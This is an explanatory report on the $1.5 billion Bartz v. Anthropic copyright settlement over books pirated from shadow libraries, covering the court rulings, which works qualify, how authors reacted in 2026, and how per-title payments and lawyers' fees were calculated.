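# How authors reacted to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement

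## What was the case about, and what did the court approve?

In August 2024, three authors filed *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright lawsuit, in San Francisco against Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. To settle it, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the owners of 482,460 books that it had downloaded from shadow libraries, which are websites that offer pirated books. A federal judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The suit was a class action, in which a few named people sue for everyone in the same position. The settlement binds all of those people except the ones who opted out, who gave up payment and kept the right to sue on their own.

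### The downloads and the lawsuit

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021, and the company began collecting pirated books within weeks. Judge William Alsup, who presided over the case until the end of 2025, recounted this history in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Co-founder Ben Mann first downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The two libraries overlapped heavily, so Anthropic's engineers compared the catalogues beforehand and took from PiLiMi only what LibGen lacked.

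Anthropic could have bought the books, but Alsup quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 the company began buying millions of print copies, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the scans and the pirated files in one central library, from which its engineers picked books to train language models. Most of what followed in the case depended on whether copies had been pirated or bought.

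Thriller writer Andrea Bartz and non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024. Anthropic had pirated at least two books by each of them. Their original complaint challenged both the piracy and the use of their books to train Anthropic's AI models.

On 23 June 2025, Alsup ruled on whether Anthropic's copying was fair use, the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission or payment. He held that training language models on the books was fair use, and that scanning purchased copies was too. Downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not, and he ordered a trial on it. The ruling did not make Anthropic liable for the piracy. Only Anthropic had asked for a ruling without a trial, so Alsup had to take the authors' version of the facts about the piracy as true, and they would still have had to prove it to a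 jury.

### From three authors to a class

On 17 July 2025 Alsup let the three authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners. His *Order on Class Certification* (2025) approved a single class, for LibGen and PiLiMi. It refused the authors' requests for a Books3 class, because those files came with too little information to identify titles and authors reliably, and for a class covering the scanned books. Two of the approved class's three formal representatives are companies, because Bartz and Johnson had moved their rights into firms that they own or co-own. Graeber represents the class as an individual.

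Certification increased Anthropic's potential liability because US copyright law lets a court award statutory damages for each work without proof of loss. These range from $200 for an innocent infringer to $150,000 for a wilful one. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025), Anthropic said it was under "inordinate pressure" to settle, with more than $1 trillion at risk in a trial set for December. Seven million copies at the maximum rate would come to about that much, but this was a theoretical ceiling. The books eventually included in the settlement would have come to about $72 billion at the same rate, and Anthropic had asked a federal appeals court to review the certification.

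The two sides signed an outline of terms on 25 August 2025 and a full agreement on 5 September. A judge must approve a class settlement twice. Preliminary approval allows the lawyers to notify class members, and final approval comes after the members have had a chance to file claims, object or opt out. At the first hearing, on 8 September, Alsup postponed his decision, partly because he suspected that lawyers and publishers were working out a side deal at the authors' expense. He gave preliminary approval at the second hearing, on 25 September.

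In the court's *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025), filed on 23 December, Alsup wrote that he would take inactive status "in a few days" and that a successor would decide the lawyers' fees. The case went to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who held the final hearing on 14 May 2026. Nine weeks later, she approved the settlement, cut the lawyers' fees and dismissed the suit in the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

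The piracy claim was settled before a jury heard it. To approve a settlement, a judge must find it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge weighs the deal against the risks of continuing the case and does not decide who would have won.

Two law firms have since appealed because Martínez-Olguín left them out of the fee award, as Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), an appeal about fees alone does not stop the settlement from taking effect. By November 2026, the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments for the week of the 23rd.

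### Which books qualify

The settlement covers 482,460 books, about one for every fifteen of the more than seven million files Anthropic took. Publishers Weekly explained when the deal became public that some files were duplicates and others were not books. Many titles also had no US copyright registration. The class definition includes a test for each of these problems.

A book must first have an ISBN, the standard number for a published edition, or an ASIN, the number Amazon gives to items it sells, including self-published e-books. The lawyers can use these numbers to match a pirated file to a title, and the title to its entry at the US Copyright Office.

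To pass the registration test, a book must have been registered within five years of its first publication. The registration must also date from before 10 August 2022, which the agreement treats as the day of Anthropic's download, or from within three months of publication. A novel published in 2012 passes if it was registered in 2013 but fails if it was registered in 2019, seven years after publication. A book published in mid-June 2022 and registered at the end of August passes because it was registered within three months.

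These rules excluded authors whose books Anthropic had copied in the same way, but Alsup had two reasons for them. First, a class is easier to maintain when all its members have the same remedy. Under US law, the owner of a book registered in time can seek statutory damages, while other owners must prove what they lost. Second, a registration made within five years of publication counts as evidence that the facts on the certificate are true, so the lawyers did not have to prove nearly half a million copyrights one by one.

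Finally, the book must be on the Works List, which the authors' lawyers compiled from files that Anthropic handed over in the lawsuit, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search tips*. Alsup added a sentence restricting the class to listed works in the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), a change from the class he had certified in July 2025. A book that met every other test but was missed by the compilers is therefore outside the case. Without the added sentence, its author might have received no notice and no money and still have faced an argument, years later, that the settlement had wiped out the claim. Anthropic also accepted, for the purposes of the settlement, that every listed work meets the tests, so a claimant only has to show ownership.

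Authors have confused the Works List with a list of pirated books that *The Atlantic* published in March 2025. Some writers found their titles in the magazine's list but not in the settlement. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025) explains that the magazine compiled its list later, and that the settlement includes only books Anthropic itself downloaded in 2021 and 2022.

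The class consists of the people and firms that legally or beneficially own the right to reproduce a listed book. Under copyright law, a legal owner holds the right itself, while a beneficial owner has transferred it in return for royalties, as most authors do when they sign with a publisher. An author and a publisher can therefore both belong to the class for the same book, but they have to divide a single payment. The class excludes Anthropic's directors, officers and employees, as well as staff of federal agencies and of the court.

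### What the members gave up

In return for payment, the members promised not to sue Anthropic over what it did with the listed books up to 25 August 2025. This promise, called a release, explicitly covers torrenting (downloading and sharing files through a peer-to-peer network), scanning, keeping the copies, and using them, "including training, research, development, and production of AI models".

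The release covers more than the trial would have. By the summer of 2025 the only issue left for a jury was the pirated library, and Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025) pointed out the difference. An author with a listed book can no longer sue Anthropic for training on it before the cut-off date, whether from a pirated file or a scan. Alsup had already ruled against the authors on training, but they could have appealed, and the release ended that chance.

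The release does not cover claims about the output of AI models, so an author who finds that Claude reproduces passages from a listed book may still sue, even if Claude produced them years ago. It also does not cover anything Anthropic does after 25 August 2025, and the agreement states that it gives no licence to torrent, scan or train on any copyrighted work. It protects only Anthropic and its staff, so the lawsuits against other AI companies continue. All claims over books that are not on the Works List remain, including claims over the same downloads. The Authors Guild told its members in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) that the settlement "sets no ceiling on what authors can pursue going forward".

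For now, these open claims are weaker than they may sound. Alsup's ruling that training is fair use still stands in his court, and an author who sued Anthropic over new training on a purchased copy would have to overcome it. The three authors had not alleged any infringing output from Claude, and Alsup wrote that they could bring such a case if the facts ever supported one.

The release also binds people who never replied. Under the class notice, *Bartz et al v Anthropic PBC notice*, the outcome for a member who did nothing depended on the other owners of the same book. If a publisher claimed and confirmed the author's share, the author might be paid anyway. If the publisher opted the book out, it was out for the author as well. If neither acted, neither was paid, and both lost the right to sue over the released claims. It therefore mattered a great deal whether the notice arrived. The administrator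 sent it by post and email to 594,945 possible members, and Martínez-Olguín accepted figures showing that it had reached at least one possible owner for 99.5 percent of the listed works.

### The duty to destroy the files

Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and every copy made from them, and certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it has done so. The agreement sets the deadline at thirty days after final judgment, which is 19 August 2026. Anthropic doesn't have to destroy anything it must preserve by law or court order, so files that are evidence in other lawsuits may remain after that date.

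Martínez-Olguín counted the destruction as a benefit to the class, but it is limited because the agreement explicitly excludes scans of purchased books. Anthropic had bought and scanned all nine of the books that Bartz, Graeber and Johnson put at issue in the suit, so it may keep digital copies of them all. The duty to destroy doesn't cover trained models either. When one author asked for their deletion, Martínez-Olguín answered that this went beyond the settlement.

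### What the money is for

The settlement pays authors for claims over pirated copies of their books, not for training Claude on them, as many people believed. Every listed title gets the same amount, about $3,000 before costs, whether Anthropic downloaded the book and never used it again or fed it into a model many times. Alsup's explanation was that Anthropic had "pirated works alike". The class members also gave up their past training claims, and part of the $1.5 billion may have bought Anthropic safety from an appeal on that point, but the agreement sets no separate price for it.

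The headlines went further than the evidence in saying that pirated books were used to train Claude. The full headline of Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press report, continues with "used to train Claude". ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) has nearly the same wording. Anthropic denies it. In the agreement, the company represents that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any of its commercially released language models. Martínez-Olguín quoted that sentence in the final order as Anthropic's representation and made no finding on whether it is true.

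The sentence covers only models that Anthropic released commercially, and it does not mention Books3. Alsup had written in June 2025 that Anthropic used different portions of Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi to train different language models. A month later he added that its models suffered a "performance hit" once it stopped training on pirated copies. Alsup's account and Anthropic's can both be true if the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi were ones that the company kept for research or never sold. The court record does not settle whether they were. Alsup complained that Anthropic had resisted showing which copies went into which models, and that it had handed over a spreadsheet with the contents of its training data and then taken it back. The dispute about that spreadsheet was still pending when he ruled on fair use, and the case settled before a trial could test the company's account.

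## What did authors say in July and August 2026?

Charles Graeber was proud of the settlement but would not call it a full win, and said the case had left him "much poorer". Andrea Bartz hoped the settlement would be the first of many steps. The Authors Guild praised the approval, while other writers' organisations reported it with less enthusiasm. Class members who had to share their payments with publishers made the angriest comments.

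### Whom the press quoted

NPR, the US public radio network, published *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) on 27 July 2026, a week after the approval. The only authors Veltman quoted were Graeber and Bartz, two of the three lead plaintiffs, who gave their opinions of the settlement. The third, Kirk Wallace Johnson, does not appear in the report. Veltman also spoke to the Authors Guild's policy director and an outside copyright lawyer, and Anthropic sent a statement. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 21 July quoted a lawyer for the plaintiffs but no authors.

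Two authors are very few for a class of this size. Authors had filed 90,476 claims by 19 March 2026, eleven days before the deadline, according to *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys’ Fees* (2026), a brief by Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the two law firms that represented the class.

Graeber and Bartz are also unusual. They spent almost two years on the lawsuit, while most authors only had to fill in a claim form, so their burden is no guide to anyone else's. They had also helped to negotiate the settlement and had asked the court to approve it. That gave them a reason to defend it, which makes their reservations more telling than the same words from someone who wasn't involved.

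The other reactions come from organisations' websites, personal blogs and comment threads. Many commenters are anonymous, some comments are undated, and people with a grievance are more likely to post. The threads are good evidence of authors' reasons, but they don't reliably show how many authors shared each one.

NPR's legal summary is less reliable than its quotations. Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use and that the pirated library was not, but NPR says Anthropic settled after a judge ruled that it had trained Claude on millions of books without consent or payment. NPR also says Graeber's two books were used to train Claude, although Anthropic maintains that the pirated files never went into the models it sells. And NPR calls the approval a rubber stamp, although Judge Martínez-Olguín answered the objections in writing and cut about $86 million from the fee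 the lawyers requested.

### Pride in holding together

Graeber told NPR that he was proud to have been part of "a ragtag bunch of authors joined later by publishers". He said they had managed to "hold together as a class" and had won "a meaningful number" from a Goliath.

The history of the case supports much of this. When the three writers sued in August 2024, their complaint was about Books3, the smallest of the pirated collections, and nobody outside Anthropic knew how much else the company had downloaded. Their lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser told the court that the LibGen and PiLiMi files emerged only in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and only after the lawyers had filed three motions to get it. The case the writers filed was therefore much smaller than the one they settled.

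Publishers did come in later, as Graeber said. The authors' lawyers asked them to, and the publishers' own lawyers then helped compile the Works List and prepare witnesses for the trial.

Whether the class "held together" is harder to judge. Staying in took no effort, but other law firms ran advertising campaigns to persuade authors to leave and sue separately. In early February 2026, a week before the opt-out deadline, AI Humanist's *Hearing from Judge Alsup*, a writer's newsletter, described a debate "raging" among colleagues over whether to take the money or hold out for more. Members withdrew only 1,802 of the 482,460 titles. Claiming did require action, and by April owners had claimed 91 percent of the list. By those measures the class held together well, though authors could claim the money without sharing Graeber's pride.

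The Authors Guild, the largest of the groups that commented, welcomed the final order and was proud of its own part. It had supplied contact details so that the administrator could find authors and tell them about their rights. The Guild was hardly a neutral judge of the result, because it had backed the deal for ten months. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025), it had signed a joint declaration in support of the settlement in September 2025, along with Novelists, Inc., Romance Writers of America, Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America, and Sisters in Crime.

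### Vindication

Some authors valued the payment mainly as proof that Anthropic had wronged them. Bartz's essay from autumn 2025, *Why I Sued Anthropic*, explains why. It traces her first novel, *The Lost Night*, to an idea she typed out in September 2014. She wrote for two years before looking for an agent, every publisher rejected the first version, and the book came out in February 2019. On 19 August 2023 she searched for her name in a database *The Atlantic* had made of pirated books used to train AI. This database was older than the list that authors later confused with the Works List. Her novel was there, and she felt "robbed, betrayed, and profoundly violated". She sued Anthropic exactly a year later.

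She greeted the settlement with the words "Guardrails and consequences—welcome to the party." Her essay described the injury as a company taking years of her work without asking, and hardly mentioned lost sales. A penalty could address that injury even if it made nobody rich.

Graeber similarly told NPR in July 2026 that the settlement money reaffirms that piracy is a crime. The Authors Guild wrote that the settlement "resoundingly" establishes that downloading books from pirate sites on an industrial scale "carries a hefty price tag". On 5 August the crime novelist Dana Stabenow thanked the Guild on her blog for "holding all those AI feet to the fire".

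Johnson writes non-fiction and founded the List Project, a charity that has helped to resettle more than 2,500 Iraqi refugees. His comments on the settlement are older. In a statement that Lieff Cabraser published on 22 September 2025, he called it an important moment for the principle "that it's wrong to steal" and said people did not have to sacrifice everything they once valued "on the altar of big tech". After Alsup gave his preliminary approval three days later, all three plaintiffs said in a joint statement, which Bloomberg Government quoted, that the decision brought them "one step closer to real accountability for Anthropic".

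The Guild's phrase about a price tag fits the outcome better than Graeber's remark about crime, because this was a civil case that ended without a finding of liability. The authors' best legal support, Alsup's ruling on the pirated library, came before the settlement and did not depend on it. The settlement added a cost. As a private agreement, it does not bind other judges, but another company considering downloading a shadow library now knows what Anthropic paid.

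### What the case cost the plaintiffs

Graeber was proud, but he also told NPR that the case had involved a great deal of travel and long discussions of strategy, and that he had turned down many jobs. The irony, he said, was that the settlement had left him "much poorer".

Graeber had described the same sacrifice more cheerfully in a statement that Lieff Cabraser published in September 2025. He recalled phoning to offer his help as soon as he heard about the piracy. He said that representing the class was now his "top job", whatever his earlier deadlines, and called it an honour. He was then asking a judge to approve the settlement and had good reason to sound committed. By July 2026 the settlement had been approved, and he could speak more freely about the sacrifice.

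The court record confirms that the work was real. In her final order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Martínez-Olguín listed what Bartz, Graeber and Johnson had each done:

- They reviewed court filings and answered extensive requests for evidence.
- They prepared for and sat through depositions, in which the other side's lawyers question a witness under oath.
- They travelled to San Francisco for several hearings.
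- They took a large part in negotiating the settlement, including the plan for dividing the money.
- They filed sworn statements in support of preliminary approval.
- They edited the notices and the claim form, and explained the settlement to other authors.

Their lawyers added that the three had checked the method for assembling the Works List. Martínez-Olguín concluded that they had "treated their responsibilities to the Class as their jobs". Her order does not include their total hours. Bartz wrote of "hundreds of hours" in the autumn of 2025, many months before final approval.

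US courts often pay lead plaintiffs a service award for such work, out of the settlement fund and on top of their share as class members. The award can also compensate them for financial or reputational risk, and it recognises that they enforced the law on other people's behalf. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser asked for $50,000 for each of the three, arguing that courts had approved between $80,000 and $125,000 in other very large settlements.

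Martínez-Olguín found $50,000 "unreasonable" and awarded $15,000 each. One case the lawyers cited involved technology workers who had risked retaliation at work by suing over their employers' conduct. She accepted that such a risk can justify a high award but saw no evidence of it here. She did not discuss the income a freelance writer gives up by turning down assignments, a loss Graeber described a week later.

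No class member had opposed the larger sum. One who objected to other parts of the settlement wrote that the lead plaintiffs deserved $50,000 because their cases had served as examples for everyone else. The reduction also did little for other authors, since it saved $105,000, or about 24 cents for each claimed title.

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) compared each plaintiff's award with the lawyers' pay. The fee works out at about $2,953 per hour of the lawyers' time, so the judge had apparently valued each plaintiff's contribution at about five hours of it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fee is 3.75 times the lawyers' ordinary charges, partly to reward them for the risk of earning nothing. At their ordinary average of about $788 an hour, the award would buy 19 hours, which is still a small fraction of the "hundreds of hours"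 Bartz said she had spent. If she spent 300 hours, she earned $50 an hour.

Graeber's complaint is believable, but his own figures don't prove it. His service award and about $3,100 for each of his two listed books total roughly $21,200, before tax and any publisher's share. The lawsuit lasted 23 months, so that is a little over $900 a month. An established journalist could easily lose more than that by turning down a few commissions, but Graeber did not say publicly what the jobs he refused would have paid. Any loss came from the lawsuit rather than the settlement, without which he would have faced a trial in December 2025 and probably years of appeals.

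### Was the money too little?

According to the summary line printed with Veltman's story, some people consider $3,100 a title small compensation for the threat from AI companies. Neither author she quoted said so. Graeber called the total meaningful, and Bartz did not mention the amount in the remarks Veltman quoted. Veltman herself pointed out that thousands of authors must split the money with publishers and that more than $100 million went to the lawyers.

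Other writers did hold that view, and Bartz may have been one of them. She published a second essay, *I Sued Anthropic, and the Unthinkable Happened*, on 29 September 2025. According to a blogger's summary, she criticised the damages per book as insufficient and disputed Alsup's ruling on training. If the summary is accurate, she supported the settlement but thought it too small, which is consistent for a plaintiff who might have lost everything at trial.

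On 23 July, Victoria Strauss, who warns writers about scams and bad contracts on her blog Writer Beware, called the settlement historic in *Anthropic Settlement Update*. She said the payment was well above the $750 that courts most often award for an infringed work, but "very far short" of the $150,000 maximum. She named publishers as the big winners.

She had made the same point on social media the day before and described the response as "sour". One person called it "genuinely crap" that publishers were getting half the money. An author complained of losing twice to the same publisher. It had failed to register the copyright in three of the author's books, so those earned nothing from the settlement, and it would still take half the payment for the two it had registered.

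Readers who commented under Strauss's article were even angrier. One, who said they lived as a "barely-surviving small farmer", was disgusted that a publisher that had already earned back its advances would take half. Another wrote that "theft never had it so easy" and that authors were getting "only crumbs".

Much of this anger is about how the money was divided. An author who keeps the full payment and thinks $3,100 is too little has a complaint against Anthropic or the lawyers who settled. The farmer was angry with a publisher, which would also have received half of any larger payment. The author whose books were unregistered lost money because of a publisher's paperwork, and a higher payment per title would not have changed that.

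Money may also have been the wrong remedy for some writers. When the deal became public in September 2025, Cohen (2025) suggested in his newsletter that it might not give them the "respect, recognition, and readers" they really want. Literary Hub's *On Feeling Left Out of the Anthropic Settlement*, a comic essay by an author whose book was not included, supports his point. The author compares the settlement to a party for famous writers and longs to have been pirated too, so as to have at least one thing in common with Zadie Smith and Michael Chabon.

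### Fear of what comes next

Bartz was more worried about the future than about the payment. She told NPR that AI companies are using their models "to essentially try to put us out of a job". The settlement does little to address that fear, because it covers only past conduct and leaves Alsup's ruling on training unchanged.

Anthropic's statement to NPR began with that ruling. Aparna Sridhar, one of the company's senior lawyers, said, "Training AI on books is fair use under copyright law". She added that most authors and publishers had claimed their money and that the company looked forward to closing the matter. Although Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, it could still say it had won on the question it cared about most. Veltman made a similar observation herself, which helps explain why her report describes authors' feelings as mixed.

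Even so, Bartz was encouraged by the growing number of copyright suits against AI companies. She urged authors to keep fighting and proposed an international treaty to cover companies abroad. She hoped her own lawsuit would be "the first of many steps" towards fairer conditions for creative workers.

Bartz had already called the settlement "only a first, corrective step" in her autumn 2025 essay. She wrote that she and the other plaintiffs had pushed one rich company "a few inches toward a more ethical path forward". She also asked readers to switch off AI features in their software and to seek out art, music and podcasts made by people. She seems to have seen the lawsuit from the start as one part of a longer campaign, and by that standard a partial win was not a disappointment.

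Rachel Geman, one of the lead lawyers for Bartz and the rest of the class, spoke in the same terms in Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, saying "This is just the start". Geman has a business reason to expect more, since the firms that ran this case also represent clients suing other AI companies. Bartz made her remark about a first step months earlier, so she need not have borrowed it from Geman.

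Some writers' main grievance was the ruling on training. Shortly before the approval, Nicorvo (2026) called Anthropic's fair use "Frankensteinian" in *A Clanker of a Creator*, an essay for *Poets & Writers* magazine. He stressed that most of what the company had done with its library was lawful under Alsup's decision. An author who shares his view could accept the payment and still believe that writers had lost the more important argument, over training.

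At least one author felt the opposite. A reader of Writer Beware reported that a relative with several scholarly books in the settlement was happy that the books help Claude answer people's questions, and also happy to receive money for the piracy. The comment is second-hand and undated, but the attitude is understandable because most scholars live on a salary and write to be read and used. A machine that spreads their findings threatens them less than it threatens a thriller writer who lives on royalties.

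### Practical and neutral responses

Several writers and organisations were more interested in the settlement's details than in whether authors had won. Two days after the order, the Textbook and Academic Authors Association published *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026). Pawlak repeated the judge's findings and explained how claimants could settle disputes over their shares, but offered no opinion on the result. Disputes were a particular concern for the association's members because the plan has no standard split for educational books, so textbook authors and their publishers must work out the shares case by case. Pawlak wrote that owners withdrew .03 percent of the titles from the settlement, but the correct figure is 0.37 percent.

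Authors Alliance was similarly restrained and did not say whether authors should be pleased. In an article on 21 July, it noted that the strongest objections had come from people the settlement left out, and said the order might lead more of them to sue. It called the lawyers' fee modest compared with their first request but "very large" by any ordinary measure.

Along with its praise, the Authors Guild told members that every dollar the judge had cut from the fees would stay in the fund for authors, and it hoped that payments would begin quickly. The novelist Courtney Milan, whose posts Writer Beware reproduced, responded to the order by updating her calculation of what each title would earn.

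Martínez-Olguín cited three letters of support that she had received from class members before the approval. One came from Heidi Bond, a former Supreme Court clerk. According to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, Bond supported the settlement but was uneasy about when the lawyers would collect their fees and about Anthropic's financial prospects.

Indifference is the hardest reaction to find because people who do not care about the settlement seldom write about it. By mid-April 2026, about 42,000 of the listed titles were still unclaimed. Some of the rights holders may have decided the money was not worth the trouble, but others may have died, moved or missed the notices, and the figures do not show how many fall into each group.

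Stabenow found the settlement website easy to use and thanked whoever had built it, since she has no staff to file claims for her. But she advised other writers to wait until "actual dollars drop into your bank account" before doing "a little dance". The first payments were not due until late November.

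## How much does an author receive for a title, and when?

An author who owns all the rights to a listed book should receive about $3,180 once interest is added, and one who shares equally with a publisher should receive about $1,590. The first payment, $2,203.56 per title before any split, was scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026. The rest depends on a deposit that Anthropic owes by about 19 December.

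### From $1.5 billion to about $3,100 a title

An equal split of the $1.5 billion among the 482,460 listed books would be $3,109 each. Actual payments differ because costs come out first and the rest goes only to claimed books.

In the calculation that Writer Beware reproduced in July, Courtney Milan subtracted four sums:

- $101,561,111 for the lawyers' fees.
- $2,635,197 for expenses they had already paid, such as experts and legal research.
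- $18,220,000 as a reserve for future costs, most of it for the settlement administrator.
- $45,000 for the three service awards.

That leaves about $1,377.5 million. Milan divided this by the 440,490 books that owners had claimed by mid-April and got $3,127.28 per book. By her figures, the shares left by unclaimed books slightly more than offset the costs. If owners had claimed every book on the Works List, they would have received only $2,855 per book.

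*Status Report* (2026), which Class Counsel Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser filed on 2 September, gives the final count of claimed books as 449,731, or 93 percent of the list. That is 9,241 more than the earlier count. Because more books share the same money, the payment falls to $3,063 before interest, and the unclaimed books offset only about four-fifths of the costs. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide for authors updated on 23 November, still gives the older count.

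None of the money for unclaimed books goes back to Anthropic, so it is shared among the claimants. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement*, the money from any cheque not cashed within 90 days also returns to the fund for the other claimants. Only money that would cost too much to distribute goes to charity.

Some people had hoped for much more than $3,000 per title. Writer Beware cited some estimates that fewer than 10 percent of members file claims in a typical class action. If owners had claimed only a tenth of the titles on this list, the payment would have been about $28,500 per title. The high turnout kept payments close to the original estimate.

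Interest raises these amounts slightly. Class Counsel expected the fund to have earned about $33 million in interest by mid-November, or $73 a title. Anthropic's last deposit has also accrued interest since 25 September 2025, at the three-month US Treasury bill rate. The interest paid so far implies a rate of roughly 3.75 percent a year, at which the last deposit would add nearly $50 a title, for a total of about $3,180. Late claims, tax on the fund's interest and any unspent part of the cost reserve could still change that figure slightly.

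### What three writers receive

The settlement pays the same amount for every title, so an author's payment depends on how many people own the rights. For trade and university press books, the author's side and the publisher's side each get half by default. Co-authors then divide the author's half.

| Who is paid | Whole payment, before interest | First payment |
|---|---|---|
| A self-published author who owns all the rights | $3,063 | $2,203.56 |
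| An author who shares equally with a publisher | $1,532 | $1,101.78 |
| Each of two co-authors who share equally with a publisher | $766 | $550.89 |

Interest should add about 4 percent to the full payments, and the first payments already include some of it. An author whose rights have reverted is in the same position as a self-published author, but some authors and publishers have disagreed over whether the rights reverted.

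Graeber has two books on the list. The $3,100 per title that NPR reported must be the amount before the publisher's share, because a title would have to earn $6,200 for an author to keep $3,100 after an equal split. The Authors Guild had likewise told its members in October 2025 that the estimate of about $3,000 was for the whole book, before author and publisher split it.

If Graeber owns all the rights to both books, he receives about $6,126 before interest. If he shares both equally with publishers, he receives about $3,063. With his service award, that would be less than $800 for each month of the lawsuit. He did not say publicly how his contracts divide the money.

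### How the lawyers' fee fell

The lawyers' fee was the largest deduction, and it could have been three times as large. The original notice to class members mentioned 25 percent of the fund, or $375 million. In December 2025 Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser asked for 20 percent, or $300 million, according to *Bartz Class Counsel file motion for attorneys fees* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright cases.

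PYMNTS, a business news site, citing Reuters, reported that the firms had set aside a quarter of that request, $75 million, for Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, Edelson, and Oppenheim + Zebrak. These three firms had helped to coordinate authors and publishers, but the court had never appointed them to represent the class. Anthropic objected too. Lidgett (2025), in *Nonclass Attys' $75M Fee Request Too High, Anthropic Says*, quoted the company as seeing "scant justification" for the $75 million. Anthropic owed $1.5 billion however the lawyers and the class divided it.

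On 19 March 2026 the two appointed firms reduced their request to 12.5 percent, or $187.5 million. Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* (2026), a law firm's note, attributed the change to concerns from the court and challenges from a small number of commenters. Two-thirds of the reduction came from dropping the other firms' $75 million, and the rest came from cutting the appointed firms' own share from $225 million to $187.5 million.

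Judge Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fee again in her final order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She declined to award a percentage of the fund because the settlement was so large that this would give the lawyers a "windfall". Instead, she started from their hours and hourly rates, a method US courts call the lodestar. The firms reported 22,490.6 hours by December 2025 and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027. At rates from $550 to $2,250 an hour, this came to $27,082,963.

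Courts may then multiply that base. The $187.5 million request was 6.92 times the base. Federal courts in the region generally use multipliers between one and four. Martínez-Olguín used 3.75, which made the final award nearly 6.8 percent of the fund.

If the lawyers had received a $300 million fee, the payment for each claimed title would have been about $2,622 before interest. The lawyers' own reduction added $250, and the judge's added another $191. An author who shares the payment equally with a publisher gained about $220 from the two cuts.

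The lawyers are also waiting for part of their fee. They collect it as the class is paid, so only 70 percent was due with the first distribution. Martínez-Olguín is holding back a tenth of the fee until they account for the payments, and she may reduce it if they work fewer hours than they predicted. They also need her permission to spend the cost reserve.

### The appeals over fees

All three firms she left out have appealed. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, which worked with the publishers, filed a joint notice. Cowan DeBaets filed its own and said it did not want to change the total, so if it wins, money would move from one group of lawyers to another.

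Authors could in theory receive less if the publishers' lawyers won a fee on top of the existing award, but even the full $75 million once meant for all three firms would come to only $167 a title. Class Counsel told the court that Anthropic's last $450 million would more than cover any reserve the appeals might require, so the first payment could go ahead while the appeals continued.

An appeal against the settlement itself would have been more serious because it could have stopped all payments. Stacy Werner, a class member whose objections the judge had rejected, posted an appeal request on 25 August. Milan feared it might cause a substantial delay. Class Counsel answered that the deadline had passed six days earlier and that Werner's document was not a valid notice of appeal, and the settlement went ahead.

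### Anthropic's four instalments

Authors are receiving their money in stages because Anthropic agreed to pay in stages:

- $300 million within five business days of preliminary approval on 25 September 2025.
- $300 million within five business days of final approval on 20 July 2026.
- $450 million plus interest by 25 September 2026.
- $450 million plus interest by 25 September 2027.

The last two payments could fall due earlier if Anthropic sold at least $5 billion of preferred stock to investors or raised at least $10 billion in a stock market listing. Anthropic paid the third instalment on 19 August 2026, five weeks before the latest date allowed. That was exactly thirty days after final approval, when the agreement required payment if the company had already completed a large enough financing.

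Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 brought forward the fourth payment. Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools, put the proceeds at about eight times the threshold for early payment in *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Anthropic must pay within thirty days of the listing's final closing, so the deadline moved from September 2027 to about 19 December 2026. On 23 November the Authors Guild wrote that Anthropic had not yet made the deposit, and that the Guild expected the remaining 30 percent to go out quickly once it did.

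If Anthropic pays late, it has thirty days to correct this before it owes a penalty rate of the Treasury bill rate plus 9 percent a year. Authors had faced a greater risk that the company might run out of money before 2027. After a listing of that size, it is much less likely to be unable to pay the $450 million.

### The first payment

The agreement suggested payment within 28 days of the settlement taking effect, so the administrator could have sent money in September. But the agreement also let Class Counsel choose a later date, and many claims were not ready. Claimants first had to see who else had claimed each title and what share each wanted. The administrator gave them 30 days to resolve disagreements, then extended this to 60.

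Class Counsel initially promised payment by 15 November. They and Anthropic moved the expected date to the week of 23 November in a joint filing on 23 October, summarised in PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, told claimants that a scheduled payment would go ahead unless they disputed it by 20 November. Payments for titles still in dispute would come in a later round.

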